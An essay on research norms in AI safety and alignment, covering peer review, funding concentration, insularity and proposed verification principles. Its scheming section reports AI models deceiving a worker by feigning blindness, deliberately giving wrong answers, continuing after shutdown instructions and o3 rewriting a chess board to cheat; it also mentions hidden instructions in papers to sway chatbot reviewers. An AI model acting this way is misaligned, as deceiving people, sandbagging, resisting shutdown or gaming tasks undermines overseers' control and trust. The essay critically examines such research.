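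In a pilot study for the 2026 paper *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University read ten alignment papers and looked for any mention of an independent check, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. None of the ten mentioned one, though nine discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true share that mention an independent check could be as high as 28%. New papers can also rarely cite replications of their own results, because nobody has had time to do them, and the pilot did not include ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so the result is less damning than it looks.

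Defenders of the forums can point out that peer review in machine learning isn't working well either. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and some overworked academics leave it to ChatGPT. The ICML conference has condemned this practice, and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, noted that most people have already seen the big papers on social media before the conference. Alignment researchers who post their work online are doing much the same as other machine learning researchers.

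This is a good reason not to wait for a conference, but it doesn't justify doing without outside readers. A funder can recruit them itself, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI's work.

### Reinventing what neighbours already know

Researchers who don't follow a neighbouring field may spend months on a problem it solved years ago. Some specialists in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, make this complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. They told the publication Transformer that the newcomers barely engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the subject "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

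A reviewer from natural language processing would probably have caught some of the repetition, but nobody seems to have counted how many papers repeat earlier work. The two groups also overlap somewhat. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that academics had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. The older field also benefited from the students and money the newcomers brought.

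*What Is AI Safety?* points out that a discipline's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts politicians consult. Research on biased algorithms or privacy aims to reduce harm from AI, but people in AI safety often treat it as marginal. A newcomer who learns the subject from them may never see methods that would have been useful.

### A few funders and a lot of friends

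A field that depends on a few donors can lose its funding suddenly. The Future Fund, where Ahmed's team began its research, closed after FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Even a reliable donor can distort research without meaning to. Researchers who criticise a funder and then fail to get a grant cannot know whether the criticism was the reason, so the safest course is to say nothing. Transformer disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. That makes its decision to publish the criticism more impressive, but it also suggests how hard it is to find people who know the field well and don't depend on the same money.

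For years, though, hardly anyone else was willing to pay. A field can succeed with concentrated funding, as molecular biology did when the Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of its early research. People disagree about what public money would change. Ahmed sees the National Science Foundation's programme, which Open Philanthropy co-funded, as a way for the community to push its ideas into traditional institutions. Someone who thinks alignment needs more outside scrutiny could welcome the programme because it brings in academics who have no obligations to the community. Which view is right depends largely on who reviews the proposals and how free they are to reject them.

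Personal ties make the conflicts of interest harder to judge. Most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners at other safety organisations or at the companies building the most advanced AI. METR, which tests those companies' models, started as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The people Transformer spoke to generally thought researchers handled such conflicts in good faith, but readers of a METR report have to take that on trust.

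Academics also marry each other, and in any small field many people know one another. Closeness may also help people develop new ideas. In *aog's Shortform*, aog argues that members of an "intellectual scene" can develop ideas that would seem odd to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework. aog identifies several scenes within AI safety, including one around MIRI and LessWrong that wants to pause or stop AI development, and another around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic that works on practical safety techniques. In Zollman's network model, limited contact between researchers can similarly keep an unpopular idea alive. But this works only if the groups are separate, and many of these people share funders, offices and friends. Delbrück's phage group was also a close circle, which had both benefits and drawbacks.

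### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Researchers who are afraid of dangerous AI may be too quick to see it in an ambiguous experiment. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, and compared that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which also funds alignment research, and they wanted better methods because they took the risk seriously.

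The ape studies seemed to go very well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned over 1,000 signs. But the researchers mostly noted the most impressive signs, and didn't work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Some had practically raised the apes as their own children.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. He documented all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers so that he could analyse them statistically. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, just asked for an orange again and again. After Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the research.

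Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, but the researchers had instructed them to, so the models may have shown only that they follow instructions.

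Frightening details can also make an ordinary result look worse. Suppose researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as it can at all costs, and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, it appears to be resisting human control. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, such as asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent there, the shutdown result has more to do with contradictory instructions than with self-preservation.

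Summerfield and colleagues also objected to how researchers described their results. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and the researchers concluded that models can tell when someone is testing them. But a model that can recognise a test in someone else's conversation may not recognise when it is being tested itself. As far as Summerfield's group could tell, none of the main studies it cited had been formally peer reviewed. Most came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that extremely capable AI might arrive soon.

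Whether a study needs a control condition depends on the claim being tested. To estimate how often models deceive people in normal use, researchers need to know how often the models would give the same answers without any intent to deceive. But one clear failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model always obeys its rules. Deception is also hard to study without words like "believe", since deceiving people means trying to make them believe something false. Summerfield and colleagues did accept at least one result, that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

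Working at universities did not keep the ape researchers from making these mistakes. Terrace was at Columbia when he started out with the same hopes as everyone else, and he changed his mind because he had complete records. Researchers who study scheming in AI are better placed in this respect, since they generally release their code and data for others to check. The comparison is limited, though, because AI systems have advanced quickly since 2025, while apes stayed roughly as intelligent as before, so doubts about a study of an older model are no reason to think that newer models can't scheme.

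### What insiders said

If outsiders had misunderstood the field, people inside it should disagree with them. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Among other things, he asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, which is close to the question Ahmed wanted its leaders to answer.

| Complaint | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
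|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Insularity | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, probably for the worse | 5 |
| Too much deference to a few leaders | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |

These figures are minimums, because McLean did not ask everyone about each complaint. Two of the eight who mentioned insularity wanted more contact with academia, and another two thought the community had been too dismissive of AI ethics. Ajeya Cotra criticised MIRI and others for keeping results secret. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because some people wanted to work only with those who thought like them.

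Alex Turner criticised long arguments that relied on loose analogies and were never checked against experiments. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, arguing that theory was the best they could do because they had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. This is a good defence of doing theory but not of doing it without outside review, since mathematicians do theory too and still send their proofs to outside referees.

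The interviews are evidence against the strongest charge of groupthink, since the interviewees freely criticised their own community and disagreed about what it had done wrong. But McLean had looked for diverse opinions, and everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. McLean's findings also provide less independent support for Transformer's than they seem to, because Gleave and Krueger were sources for both.

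### Proposed research norms

As a remedy, Navaie's 2026 paper proposes eight principles for research on safety and alignment, including independent verification and a structured account of what researchers still don't know. Adopting them wouldn't require anyone to join a university. Conferences, funders and laboratories would score research against the principles on a three-level scale, and a separate four-level scheme would let researchers protect dangerous or commercially confidential details. The aim is to make claims easier to check, not to certify AI systems as safe.

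In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scorers agreed well, at 0.79 on a measure where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. So people can apply the rules consistently, but the trial didn't test whether higher-scoring papers are more likely to be right.

If only one laboratory adopted the rules, it might publish more slowly than its rivals and look worse for admitting more uncertainty. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem. The field's dependence on a few funders could help, because one large donor could require dozens of organisations to undergo outside checks at once. The donor would still need to let the checkers reach conclusions it disliked.

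### Whether universities would have done better

Interviews and observation can't settle this, because nobody knows what the same people would have produced as professors. Comparing papers from universities with papers from nonprofits wouldn't settle it either, because researchers who believe they have only a few years left may choose both a nonprofit and different problems for that reason. Critics who read only the published work also can't tell how much argument preceded it. McLean did his interviews partly because many ideas in AI safety exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

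In the early years, few computer science departments would have hired someone to work on alignment, so the realistic alternative to doing the research at a nonprofit was often not doing it at all. As with cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the outsiders' exclusion doesn't make their ideas right, but it does mean they aren't solely to blame for their isolation.

That excuse has become weaker. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities and that academia has no shortage of students. Money and equipment are now bigger obstacles. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average computer science PhD stipend was about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Academics can do a lot without training such a model, but many researchers believe they need an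 industry job to work on the best models.

Universities are also subject to outside influence. In their introduction to the First Monday special issue that included Ahmed's study, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists appears to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, moving into computer science departments would free alignment researchers from some donors but expose them to pressure from the companies whose products they study.

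Researchers who work in universities can have narrow interests too. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of whom worked in academia. Those in technical research tended to see less value in studies of human subjects than the others did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Participants were recruited mainly through one conference, so the sample may not be typical. Still, the results suggest that some of the narrowness critics have noticed comes from technical training, which alignment researchers would have received in a university anyway.
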